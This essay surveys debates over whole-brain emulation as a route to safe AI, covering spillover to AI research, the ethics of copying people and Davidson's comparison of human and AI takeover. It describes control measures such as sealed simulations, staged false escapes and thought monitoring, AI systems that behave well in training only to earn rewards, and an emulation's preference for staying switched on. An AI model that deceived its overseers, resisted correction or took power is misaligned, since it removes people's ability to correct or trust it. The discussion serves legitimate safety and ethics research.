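In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates whether emulation should come first from whether anyone should promote it. Work towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead. He expected the research to lead first to AI of this kind, then to a crude and distorted version of a human mind, and only later to a faithful copy. On this view, someone who thinks emulation is the safest outcome might still do better to support building AI from scratch. Someone confident that emulation will arrive before other AI anyway has no reason to hurry it, since a later arrival leaves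 more time to prepare.

Eth accepts this as a general rule but argues that nanoscale neural probes, which could record what happens inside cells and synapses in a living brain, would favour emulation over brain-inspired AI. Neurons compute within their branches as well as passing signals along, and they influence one another through about 200 less common chemicals as well as the ten or so common neurotransmitters. Electron microscopes show fine structure only in dead tissue, and MRI scans of living brains are not detailed enough. An emulation would need the missing information, whereas a designer of brain-inspired AI could invent an algorithm to do the same job.

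The probes would also help brain-inspired AI to overtake AI from scratch, which is a change for the worse on Bostrom's ranking. Eth answers that the probes would prevent brain-inspired AI from coming first more often than they would cause it. Emulation and brain-inspired AI rely on much the same science, so they should become possible at around the same time, whereas AI from scratch could arrive much earlier or later than either. Suppose the probes speed up emulation by three years relative to brain-inspired AI, and brain-inspired AI by three years relative to AI from scratch. If brain-inspired AI was going to arrive two years before emulation, emulation would now overtake it. If AI from scratch was going to arrive ten years before brain-inspired AI, it would still arrive first.

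This depends on guesses about the gaps, and on the probes being as necessary as Eth believes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that destructive scanning and laboratory experiments on neurons could be enough. Probes that could record synapses changing in a living brain would also reveal how it learns. Eth does not count this as a drawback, but it is the knowledge that Byrnes and the essay's author least want AI developers to have.

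### What large neural networks change

When Bostrom made his ranking, it was reasonable to imagine that designers would understand an AI they built from scratch. Developers now train enormous neural networks whose inner workings are largely opaque to them. Turchin answers the spillover argument by arguing that opaque, brain-like systems already exist, so emulation research can hardly be blamed for introducing them. This removes much of Bostrom's reason for preferring AI from scratch to brain-inspired AI, but it doesn't show that speeding up either is harmless.

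A commenter on the essay went further and called the spillover "mostly moot", because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brain research. In the commenter's view, these companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments stop them, and if governments do ban such work, emulation becomes the safest thing to fund. The commenter also doubted that scanning a brain would reveal how intelligence works, since researchers can already inspect every activation in a language model and still have no theory of what it is doing.

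The author replied that this undermines the case for emulation too. An emulation could rescue humanity only if the human mind had some decisive ability that AI still lacked. A successful project would put that ability into a computer, probably some time before the emulation was complete, and others could take it. The danger would be greater during a ban, because emulation research would in effect be research into new AI algorithms.

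That reply works against anyone who wants an emulation to outthink other AI, but is weaker against someone who wants one for its motives, for instance as a trusted overseer with ordinary abilities. That person needs the copy to be faithful and affordable, and has to explain why a biological human with good software could not do the same job.

### Meeting the risk twice

Even if a project kept all its discoveries secret and safely produced emulations, humanity would still face the second transition Bostrom expected, from emulations to AI built from scratch. The structure of the brain limits what an emulation can become, so AI built from scratch would probably be more powerful eventually. If AI built from scratch came first and went well, developing emulations afterwards would add little risk.

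Developing emulations first can still be safer overall if it reduces the risk of the later move to AI by enough to offset the risk of the move to emulations. Suppose that building AI directly carried a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and the move to emulations carried 10 per cent. Emulation would then have to reduce the risk of the later move to AI from 30 per cent to below about 22 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

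Eth thinks emulations could help make AI safe. Besides having more time to think, they could help an AI learn human values. An AI could learn by observing people and being corrected by them, and fast emulations could supply far more examples and corrections than biological people. It should also be easier to connect an AI to an emulated brain than to a living one, so that a human mind could supply the wishes the AI carries out. Eth argues that if a team of highly capable emulations could not build a safe AI, biological humans would have even less chance.

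But emulations would speed up work on powerful AI as well as on safety. Byrnes similarly expects that biologically enhanced humans would do better research of both kinds and leave the overall situation much the same. Eth sees a related problem in the economy Hanson describes, where emulations are patient and careful workers but firms compete so fiercely that they may treat safeguards as optional. Emulation therefore improves the second transition only if someone can direct the extra effort mainly towards safety. Salamon hoped a project with a long lead could do this.

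The period between the two transitions might also be very short. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum post, proposes that something more productive will replace human emulations "almost as soon as they exist". The arrival of emulations could also be sudden. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* records Hanson agreeing with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that there is a sharp threshold at which a small improvement in the technology makes an emulation run much better. The first group past it could gain an enormous advantage. *Superintelligence 27* cites this possible abrupt progress as a reason to doubt that the first transition would be slower than a transition to AI.

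### Competition from redesigned minds

Faithful copies of human minds would also have to compete with minds that aren't faithful copies. A commenter on Wyeth's essay imagined two companies or governments. One employs only accurate human emulations. The other builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person, and can split into several personalities and merge again. The commenter asked which would win if people were willing to give up human compatibility for greater intelligence.

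Several people interviewed for the workshop that Wiley summarises had similar doubts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped to set up organisations that study AI risk, compared emulating people to keep up with AI to helping horses keep up with cars. He also worried about an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. If losing some of its humanity gave an emulation an advantage, competition could favour the changes that made it less safe. Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer such AI instead.

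Wyeth gave several replies. Governments could outlaw reckless modification. Emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no loss of alignment, and the responsible side would then need only a modest initial advantage to keep control of most resources. Emulations might also become intelligent enough to coordinate with one another and restrain corporations. Or a small team of early emulations might take some decisive action that ended the danger.

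The reply about a favourable start depends on how small a disadvantage it is to stay human. If the resources of redesigned minds grew only 10 per cent a year faster than those of minds that stayed human, the redesigned minds would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in about 24 years. Regulation could prevent this, but people would have strong reasons to cheat, and a world able to enforce such rules might be able to restrain dangerous AI without emulations. A small team could act decisively without agreement on rules, but this would give a few copied people the power that many opponents of the idea fear.

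### Speed, stolen computers and open research

The arguments so far mostly favour delay, but Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that if emulation is going to happen, it appears safer for it to happen sooner. Processors would be slower then, so the first emulations would be fewer or slower and society would have longer to adjust. This advantage can shrink quickly. According to the forecast in the 2026 memo, all the world's AI chips together could run about 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and about 5,000 at the end of 2027, if the technology existed.

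Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More scanned people would then be ready to run when emulation first worked, so the initial population would be larger. This order would also suit opponents worried about spillover, since it delays understanding that AI developers could use. The advice to hurry suits them much less, because faster emulation research could also speed up brain-inspired AI.

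Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. An emulation needs only a computer to run on, so anyone who can steal computing time can also acquire workers, researchers or soldiers. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. A government that feared losing its computers to a rival's emulations would have a strong motive to join an arms race or to attack first.

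Carboncopies is less worried and expects the early work to be open-source. It sees no threat of large-scale violence, partly because people would notice a malicious emulation buying hardware and using a lot of electricity. Those signs offer some protection against an attacker who has to build a new data centre, but much less against one who secretly takes over other people's data centres.

Whether openness is wise also depends on security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think publishing the technology would make it safer, and they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. If the computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may add to the danger. Someone persuaded by the spillover argument would object to publication even with perfect security, because an AI company could use a published model of the cortex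 without stealing anything.

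## The case that turning a person into an AI wrongs that person

Emulation could wrong the people it used even if it made the rest of the world safer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) surveyed the problems of making and using emulations and asked how they should influence policy. Some of these problems affect the source person, and some affect the family and friends who appear in that person's memories. The worst would affect the copy, if it can feel anything.

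### What the source person agrees to

The most likely method of emulation destroys the brain it scans. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article based on an interview with Sandberg, compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Countries that allow assisted suicide mostly reserve it for people who are dying or suffering badly. For person-based AI, by contrast, Feygin and colleagues want a volunteer between 21 and 65, in their mental prime and with no brain disease. A destructive scan would kill a healthy person who might have lived for decades.

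Feygin and colleagues mostly imagine that the source person survives, and look to medicine for precedents. The Human Genome Project, which mapped the human genetic sequence, depended on volunteers who gained neither money nor treatment. The results went into a public database, so an employer or insurer could have identified a donor and discriminated against them. The organisers therefore recruited enough donors to make each one hard to identify, and barred laboratory staff from donating in case they felt pressured to take part. Donors had to accept that nobody could guarantee their anonymity and that they could not withdraw their sequence later.

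An emulated person would be worse off. No project could hide whom it had copied, and people who object to artificial life might attack the original. The copy would know the source person's deepest secrets, and at least some of the staff who built it would too. Feygin and colleagues want the project to support the source person for life. They would also exclude researchers and their families, as the genome project excluded its staff. The worry behind that exclusion also applies to davidad's plan to copy AI safety researchers, since people who believe the world's survival depends on a project are under strong pressure to volunteer for it.

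Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissue into people, is a closer analogy for the uncertainty. The first recipients faced risks that nobody could fully list, so they had to pass rigorous screening and show that they understood the known dangers. But such a patient may badly need the organ, whereas the benefit that Feygin and colleagues offer the source person is a form of immortality, which is worth much less if the copy is somebody else.

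The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for research on people, also covers identifiable human material and data. Feygin and colleagues conclude that it applies to uploading, and arguably to later research on the emulation, because the emulation is identifiable human data. Treating the emulation as data protects the source person better than it protects the emulation. If the emulation has a mind, it is a research subject too, and the declaration gives subjects the right to withdraw at any time. The declaration also puts a subject's wellbeing ahead of the interests of science and society, which is hard to reconcile with copying someone to protect humanity.

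Feygin and colleagues admit that they cannot tell volunteers every risk. They propose a detailed consent form, proof that each volunteer understands it, and a long period in which candidates live with the research team and can still leave. They hope anyone with doubts will leave then, because later regret may have no remedy. Once the emulation is running, ethical rules may forbid switching it off.

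People can validly consent to a risk without knowing the odds, as early astronauts did, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the source person's consent worthless. The larger difficulty is that the source person also decides for the copy, who will live with most of the consequences.

### Other people's secrets

Anyone's memories are full of other people. Feygin and colleagues write that those closest to the source person will in a real sense be "uploaded as well", and suggest extending informed consent and later care to close relations. They do not discuss what should happen if a brother or a former wife refuses. Few projects would go ahead if every relative had a veto, but asking relatives would be only a courtesy if none of them could refuse. No project could ask everyone the source person had ever known, and the memories of a doctor or a priest would include the confidences of hundreds of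 people.

Developers able to read an emulation's memories might find things that the source person would never have told anyone, including other people's secrets. A memoirist may also reveal other people's secrets, but chooses which ones. Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulations, which would also protect the source person's relatives. But it would stop developers from reading the emulation's thoughts for signs of danger, an ability that Turchin counts among the safety advantages of an emulation.

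Copying would also disturb the source person's existing obligations, possibly without the agreement of their husband or wife. Sandberg asks whether a marriage would carry over to every copy, whether all the copies would be guilty of a crime the original committed before being copied, and whether they would share the original's property equally. He adds that the copies would be obvious witnesses at each other's trials because they would know so much about one another.

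### Failed emulations and Sandberg's principle

The first copies will probably be flawed. Live Science reports Sandberg's warning that poor scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after. It might be unethical to switch them off, and it is uncertain whether researchers could put them in storage while trying to make a better version. Researchers who succeeded on their hundredth attempt could be responsible for 99 damaged people.

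Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, illustrates how large the harm could be. Her makers combine the scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of incoherent processing, then about another million in a state like dreaming or psychosis, before she can think clearly. The last stage of safety testing, on many copies of her, adds ten billion years of experienced time. Emma is a composite, so her story probably overstates what a project starting from one good scan of one brain would need. But researchers would still have to guess whatever the scan did not show, and each wrong guess could produce a mind in distress.

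On present evidence, Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has human-like interests below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, ten billion years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of human-like experience.

Sandberg responds to the uncertainty with a principle of analogy. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as saying that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the simulation. According to Gizmodo, he also wants researchers to ensure that emulated animals have a good quality of life.

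The principle protects an emulation only as well as people protect the original. Laboratories may kill mice, so by analogy they may delete emulated ones. The principle is far more demanding for a human emulation. Sandberg holds that its suffering would be as bad as a human's, and that people should treat it well even if they doubt that it feels anything. The principle is least helpful with partial emulations, since an emulated piece of human cortex trained to do office work has no obvious original for comparison.

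Leaving out pain has drawbacks too. Bradley and Saad expect that disabling Emma's pain centre would make her function worse. It could also make a copy less like the original person, whose caution and sympathy may depend partly on knowing what pain is like. They add that a company has a stronger motive to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering.

Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone can settle whether software suffers. He thinks people may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain, so they would have to run the experiment before knowing whether it was permissible. Some philosophers oppose taking that risk. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports that Thomas Metzinger favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, while John Basl prefers more modest precautions.

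### Whether the copy may quit

Suppose a person signs a contract to do ten years of safety research and is then scanned, and the copy wakes up remembering the signature. Feygin and colleagues ask whether the law should hold the copy to a contract it had no part in signing. They also ask whether it would be ethical to terminate a copy that stopped work because it no longer saw the value of the project. They leave both questions open.

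Whether the copy is the same person as the source may matter less than it seems. If the copy is a new person, it has not signed the contract. If it is the same person, the contract binds it as it would have bound the source, but courts do not usually force people to keep working for an employer, though they may order someone who breaks a contract to pay compensation. In either case the copy may stop work, and deleting it for doing so would be a punishment that no employer may inflict on a human.

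An emulation that quit its job would still need a computer to run on. At the prices in the sceptical 2026 memo, running an early emulation would cost between $175 million and $700 million a year. Few emulations could pay that without their employer, so one that quit might stop running. A real right to quit would require someone to guarantee the emulation computing time, or at least safe storage until computing became cheap.

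Some philosophers think the wrong comes earlier, when someone makes a person for a purpose. Pruss (2026) argues on Kantian grounds that people make artefacts, including AI, to serve their purposes, and that making a person for this reason treats the person as a mere means. He thinks this applies even if the makers only want the AI to live its own free life, because that is still their purpose for it. He also objects that the designers of a digital person would fix its basic purposes in life.

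That second objection has less force against an emulation, whose character comes from the source person rather than a designer. The first is harder to avoid, since every proposal for person-based AI involves creating the copy to do a job. But the first objection also seems to condemn parents who have a child in the hope that the child will live freely, unless making an artefact differs morally from having a child. Bradley and Saad argue more narrowly that Emma's makers wrong her by creating her, because they want her for her usefulness, can foresee harming her, and do not inflict those harms mainly for her benefit.

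### Pausing, restoring and deleting

Sandberg explains why familiar ideas about killing fit emulations badly. Death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity for good. These harms can occur separately for an emulation. If someone destroys it and restores it from a backup, it loses only its memories since that backup. Sandberg calls such events partial deaths and thinks they seem less bad than ordinary death.

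By this reasoning, pausing a copy does it little harm if someone later restarts it. But the copy may still lose everyone it knew during a long pause, and if nobody ever restarts it, it is effectively dead.

When a copy is restored to an earlier version, it loses more the longer it has been running since that version was saved. A copy that runs at human speed loses a day if it is restored from last night's backup. If it runs a thousand times faster and the backup is a week old, it loses 19 years of experience, which is long enough to make close friends or change its mind about what matters.

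Deleting one of several copies is harder to judge. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, asks what happens if someone kills one version and leaves others running. BioEdge asks whether a being is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting the copies would respect its dignity. The loss presumably grows with the time since the copies separated. After a minute they still have almost everything in common, but after a year each has relationships and plans that the other lacks.

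Bradley and Saad take the stricter view that the versions of Emma her makers delete are distinct persons, and that deleting them is a serious wrong. The makers could hardly claim self-defence, because they created the danger themselves. Backups would not help much, because saving more versions of Emma may mean creating more persons, and someone would have to preserve all of them indefinitely.

### Control and abuse

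Supporters of emulation want a human mind partly because people know how to live with human minds. Some of them also want powers over it that nobody has over a human. Salamon suggested that developers could "carefully test and retest somebody", restarting them from the beginning each time, and then place them in very carefully designed roles. She gave the example of the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. She also said that "Big Brother" could use restarts to keep a person's goals the way he wanted. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent all this, but thought emulations would still have some advantages, such as easier coordination.

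Turchin's guardian, a copy of a human mind, would have to accept frequent restarts. Turchin lists human traits that do not suit this role, including a preference for staying switched on after finishing a task and a tendency to feel like a prisoner or a slave. That feeling might be accurate, and if so, removing it would not improve the copy's situation. Turchin separately lists the ethical concern about enslaving a human being in a simulation but does not answer it.

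Emma's makers use most of the measures that safety researchers would want for a powerful mind. Bradley and Saad compare these measures with treating a human the same way.

| Measure | Purpose | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the copy in a sealed virtual world | Prevents escape | Imprisoning an innocent person |
| Staging false escapes | Shows what the copy does when it thinks it is free | Mass deception |
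| Monitoring its thoughts | Exposes hidden plans | Total surveillance |
| Changing unwanted beliefs and goals | Keeps it aligned | Brainwashing |
| Erasing memories and restoring earlier versions | Prevents plots and allows fresh tests | Forced amnesia, and perhaps killing |
| Limiting its abilities | Keeps it controllable | Deliberately stunting someone's development |

The philosopher Long (2023) describes emulations as an "easy case" for AI welfare because they are so like humans. The safety argument depends on the same likeness. If a copy is humanlike enough for people to trust its motives, it is probably humanlike enough for these measures to be abuse. It might have human motives without feeling anything, but nobody yet knows enough about consciousness to be confident of that, and the copy would be harmed if the assumption were wrong.

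Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that reliable obedience would be a defect in a person. He counts an AI as a person if it has moral standing similar to a human's. He argues that persons with proper self-respect will not reliably serve other people's goals when these conflict with their own interests, and cannot always be relied on not to harm others. A faithful copy of a self-respecting human would therefore be neither perfectly safe nor perfectly aligned in his sense, and developers would have to damage it to make it so.

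A similar dispute about ordinary AI models arose in 2026, when Anthropic banned needless cruelty towards its models and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argued that training models to think their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. Nobody would have to teach an emulation that its welfare mattered, because it would remember living as a human.

### Whether consent solves the problem

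Supporters can reply that the source person agrees to all of this beforehand. The copy remembers agreeing, which puts it in a better position than Emma, whom nobody could ask before she existed. Chomanski argues that making an emulation imposes vulnerability on it without its consent, whereas aeroplane passengers choose to trust someone else with their lives. This argument is less obviously true of a copy that remembers choosing to be made.

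Bradley and Saad still give reasons to doubt such consent. Consent has to be informed, but Emma's safety tests work only if she doesn't know what is happening. Volunteers in psychology experiments often agree that researchers may mislead them for a while, so this objection is not decisive by itself. But those volunteers learn the truth afterwards and can complain, whereas a copy whose memory developers erase after each test can do neither. Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits other people, as doctors do before someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Consent also has to last, and if the copy's mind changes a great deal during testing, its agreement at the start does not show that it still agrees.

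A copy might also be glad to serve. Schwitzgebel's example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who has a humanlike mind and is devoted to the girl she serves. At the end of the novel, she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Bradley and Saad discuss Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's example of a conscious space probe that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data because its makers gave it that desire. If the mission is trivial enough, the probe lacks self-respect, which makes it wrong to create. Makers may also wrong a willing servant by giving it no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

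Bradley and Saad add that Emma's makers could not produce a willing servant from the outset, but would have to shape her values through long training that already wrongs her. Person-based AI partly avoids this problem, because a project could look for someone who already wants the work and formed that wish in an ordinary life, as Turchin proposes.

But the copy may change its mind, and restarts would hide this. Suppose it begins willingly, comes to hate the work after six months and asks to stop. If the developers restore it to its state on the first morning, they will have a willing copy again, and they could repeat this indefinitely. Its initial willingness would then be poor evidence that it accepts the life it is about to lead. For consent to count, somebody outside the project would have to record every refusal, and a refusal would have to bind the developers even after a restart.

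Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, thinks that nobody would knowingly upload themselves into slavery or second-class status, except perhaps as the only way to avoid death. A project that offered harsh terms might therefore attract mainly people who felt they had no alternative.

### Short runs, compensation and emergencies

Another reply is to run each copy only briefly, so that it does one task, reports its answer and ends before it has had time to suffer or grow bored. If every copy is a continuation of the same person, that person loses ten minutes of memory after a ten-minute run, much as happens with some sedatives. But a million such runs mean a million deaths if each copy is a separate person. Together, those runs would amount to only about 19 years of experience, all of it work.

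Short runs also lose much of the benefit. Salamon's 4,000 years of safety research require researchers who remember what they did yesterday. A researcher who starts over every ten minutes would be much like the patient H.M., and could not complain, look for another employer or learn that colleagues had ended in the same way.

Developers might try to make up for the harm with pay or pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's answer that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague cannot justify the theft by pointing to a pay rise they once helped her get. Compensation also has to reach the person who suffered, and a later, happier copy cannot receive it on behalf of earlier versions that developers deleted. Pay alone would not make the arrangement fair if the copy could not look for other work or spend the money. Competition would probably make generous treatment rare, as it does in farming,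 where many shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that lived well.

Some people accept that the treatment would be wrong but defend it as the lesser evil. One commenter on Dearnaley's essay thought that if people could emulate a brain but could not align AI, editing, monitoring and controlling the emulation might be the best option. The commenter called this enslavement and "pretty dystopian", but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

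Bradley and Saad urge scepticism about the defence that mistreating emulations serves the greater good, because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders in its name. A company might say that it must mistreat emulations because a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Bradley and Saad do not rule out such treatment in every case. An emergency could in principle outweigh serious wrongs to one person, as it sometimes does in war. But the defence assumes that the abuse makes people safer. The project chose the source person for their goodwill, and repeated deception and confinement would give the copy good reasons to lose it. The defence is therefore weakest when the copy is a guardian with wide powers, because it would be able to act on its grievance.

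### Equal rights and votes for copies

The most direct way to avoid wronging the copy is to give it the rights of any other adult. It could still agree to some safeguards if it knew the terms and could resign, just as humans in dangerous jobs accept searches, supervision and long periods in confined places. Secret tests, edits to its values and restarts against its will would be much harder to justify. Developers would lose the measures that Salamon and Turchin hoped would make an emulation predictable, and would have to rely more on its character and on outside checks.

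Dearnaley's proposal shows how hard it is to combine rights with control. He thinks society must either prevent uploading or give uploads rights as close to human rights as possible, since they would resent second-class status as much as anyone. But he thinks uploads are not aligned, because humans are not reliably aligned with one another. He would forbid them to use abilities such as copying themselves or thinking faster, or allow this only on conditions such as less mental privacy, changes to make them more aligned, or close supervision by an aligned superintelligence. The last condition would defeat the purpose of building an emulation first, because the emulation was supposed to help solve alignment and someone would already have solved it.

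Equal rights also create a problem with voting. Sandberg points out that if copying is easy, people could gain extra votes by making copies of themselves. Dearnaley proposes that each biological person get one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, to be shared among all their copies. Someone who uploads without dying would have to share these with their upload.

This rule works reasonably well for votes, because it removes any electoral reward for copying, but it works badly for protection from harm. If a thousand copies share one unit of moral worth, torturing one of them counts for a thousandth as much as torturing a human, although by Sandberg's principle it could hurt just as much. A better rule would probably divide political power among the copies but fully protect each one from cruelty. Even for votes, the rule becomes less fair over time. After thirty years apart,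 two copies might disagree about everything and still have to share a vote because they began as the same person.

Emulations may have no legal standing when they first appear. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, reports that some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI. Depending on its wording, such a ban could leave an emulation unable to own its hardware, sign a contract or sue.

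### Abuse on private computers

Rights would do little to protect a copy that nobody knows exists. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change it, or copy it without leaving a trace. Because copies could be made this way, one theft could lead to millions of forced labourers, as Hanson fears. Someone who enjoyed power over others could also keep a captive on a private server. Oppressed humans can sometimes strike or revolt, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. Hidden copies could do neither, so even a government that began by protecting them might gradually lose interest.

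On Chomanski's account, one person is vulnerable to another when the first needs something to flourish, only the second can provide it, and the second is free to withhold it. A captive emulation is extremely vulnerable in this sense because it depends on its owner for its surroundings, its memory and its existence. Small children are almost as dependent, but they become less so as they grow up.

Chomanski tests whether creating such a being could ever be right by imagining a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child will probably have a decent life, but the genie will implant a device that lets Balthasar kill the child or alter its personality at any time. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. Real people fall in between, and Chomanski concludes that the answer depends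 mostly on institutions that restrain whoever holds the power.

He doubts that the obvious safeguards would work. Interest groups might capture a system for licensing the makers of emulations. Several studies have found that child protection investigations do not improve children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence about how well ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg suggests running emulations on tamper-resistant hardware that they own or have legal protection over, but the officials enforcing this would be as fallible as anyone else.

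Chomanski is more hopeful about competition. Emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose among countries that compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a reason to look for badly protected emulations, since these would be potential customers. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he notes that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in abuse.

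Agencies of this kind could help an emulation that has an income and can contact the outside world, but they could do much less for one in a sealed simulation, where the owner controls every message it sends and can erase its memory of trying to escape. To find those captives, a government might have to inspect private computers on a very large scale, which would require much the same surveillance that Turchin wants his guardian to carry out.

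## Whether a benevolent human ruler would be safer than an autonomous AI

Some people would accept surveillance of private computers, and much else, if they trusted whoever was in charge of it. They propose giving one known and decent person, either biological or an emulation, final power over the most capable AI, and through it over the world. The AI would remain a tool with no aims of its own. In Turchin's version, the ruler is a guardian who mainly does police work.

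An autonomous AI with final power would need good values from the start, because nobody could overrule it. A person already shares most human values, has a record that others can examine, and would have to live in the world they governed. A single ruler could also end the race between AI companies by ordering them to stop. To be the safer choice, the ruler would only have to do less harm than the autonomous AI.

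### Plato's philosopher-kings and Popper's question

The idea of a benevolent ruler goes back at least to Plato, who argued in the *Republic* that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers. He wanted rulers to be trained and constrained as well as good. They would study until their mid-thirties, spend fifteen years in lesser offices and reach the highest one only at fifty. They would own no private property and would take turns governing, as a duty that kept them from philosophy. Modern proposals tend to keep the careful selection but drop the ban on private property and the rotation of office.

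Plato was more doubtful in the *Laws*, a late work. Its main speaker holds that no human being can have unaccountable power over all human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust. A person born with the right nature would need no laws above them, but such people hardly exist, so a city should choose the second-best option and make its officials servants of the law. In a myth from the same dialogue, the god Cronus knows of this human weakness and appoints superior spirits to govern humans, much as humans, not oxen, look after oxen. Plato's distrust of human rulers thus led him to imagine good rulers who were not human, although his practical advice was to rely on law.

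Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato was wrong to start by asking who should rule, because people who ask that will answer "the best" and then see little reason to limit that person's power. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and had often been below it. He preferred to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He cared most about whether the governed could dismiss a government without bloodshed. He added that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his policies worked, because his subjects would be afraid to complain.

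An AI that nobody can switch off fails Popper's test as badly as a dictator does. His argument is therefore a reason to reject both, but it can't be used to decide which is worse. Comparing them means assuming that one of the two will happen.

### Davidson's comparison

Davidson (2025) makes that supposition in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note for the research group Forethought. He asks whether it would be worse for a human to take over the world using AI or for an AI to do so for itself.

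Davidson expects the average AI to be kinder than the average person. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it. People still profit from small selfish acts during their lives, because nobody can watch them constantly or see their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only behaviour that looks kind, honest and helpful. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 already lived up to human moral standards better than humans do. His main doubt was whether developers would accidentally reward superhuman systems for tricking them.

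A little experimental evidence bears on the first step. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the original version of the note, collected studies in which language models played economic games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each player gains by betraying the other), compared with 37 per cent for humans. In another, communities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably learned to cooperate, while those of GPT-4o ended up betraying one another. These are old models, and as the commenter pointed out, they had no money to win or lose.

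Davidson, however, compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, because neither would be average. An AI takeover would be evidence that the AI's training had gone badly wrong. The values of future AIs could also vary far more than human values, whose range is roughly known. So even if AIs are better than humans on average, the AIs that take over could be worse than the humans who do.

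Davidson then argues for discounting this because whether a mind seizes power depends mainly on its corrigibility (its willingness to let people correct it) and its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and less on its long-term aims. An AI might have good aims and still lack restraint, so a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make it corrigible but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also doubts that its aims would be alien, because he thinks humans and machines learn much the same concepts.

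The humans who seize power worry him more. They are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people), and they might be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely of an AI. He allows that such people often mistreat others to get ahead, and would have less reason to do so once they ruled a world of abundance. He also gives great weight to competence. For example, a human ruler might blunder disastrously when making or answering threats, unless they followed an AI's advice.

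Davidson says the weakest part of his argument is that it relies on what AI systems have been like so far. Future systems may do most of their training on tasks that software can mark automatically, such as programming and games. This could give them a drive to make progress every minute or to avoid anything unnecessary to the task, and an AI ruled by such drives might do little with the future that people would value. To counter this, he suggests training a programming model in a simulated company, where it has to treat colleagues and customers well. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

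### What the replies dispute

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger thought it might be easy if developers kept to the methods that produced the early chatbots. But he expected them to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and he thought this would make alignment much harder. Developers have since come to use such training much more. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects how bad a takeover would be, as well as how likely it is. The reply was that it affects both, because it also determines the AI's values.

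Another commenter worried that an AI might behave well throughout training only to earn rewards, just as it might behave well only to pass a test. A very capable AI would earn high rewards whatever it wanted, so training could not favour kind aims over others. On this view, a takeover is hardly new evidence of bad values, since the values were probably bad all along. This accepts Davidson's point that seizing power is weak evidence about an AI's aims, but rejects his starting assumption that those aims are kind.

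Commenters also disagreed about how strange an AI's goals could be. One pointed to networks that learned a different goal from the one their trainers intended, including one that was meant to recognise tumours in photographs but learned to recognise measuring rulers. Another replied that this is evidence that an AI might not be obedient, but doesn't show that its goals would be alien, because anyone can understand the goal "find the measuring ruler". The first commenter accepted the distinction but still expected the goals of more complex systems to become harder to put into human terms, while admitting that this was an intuition.

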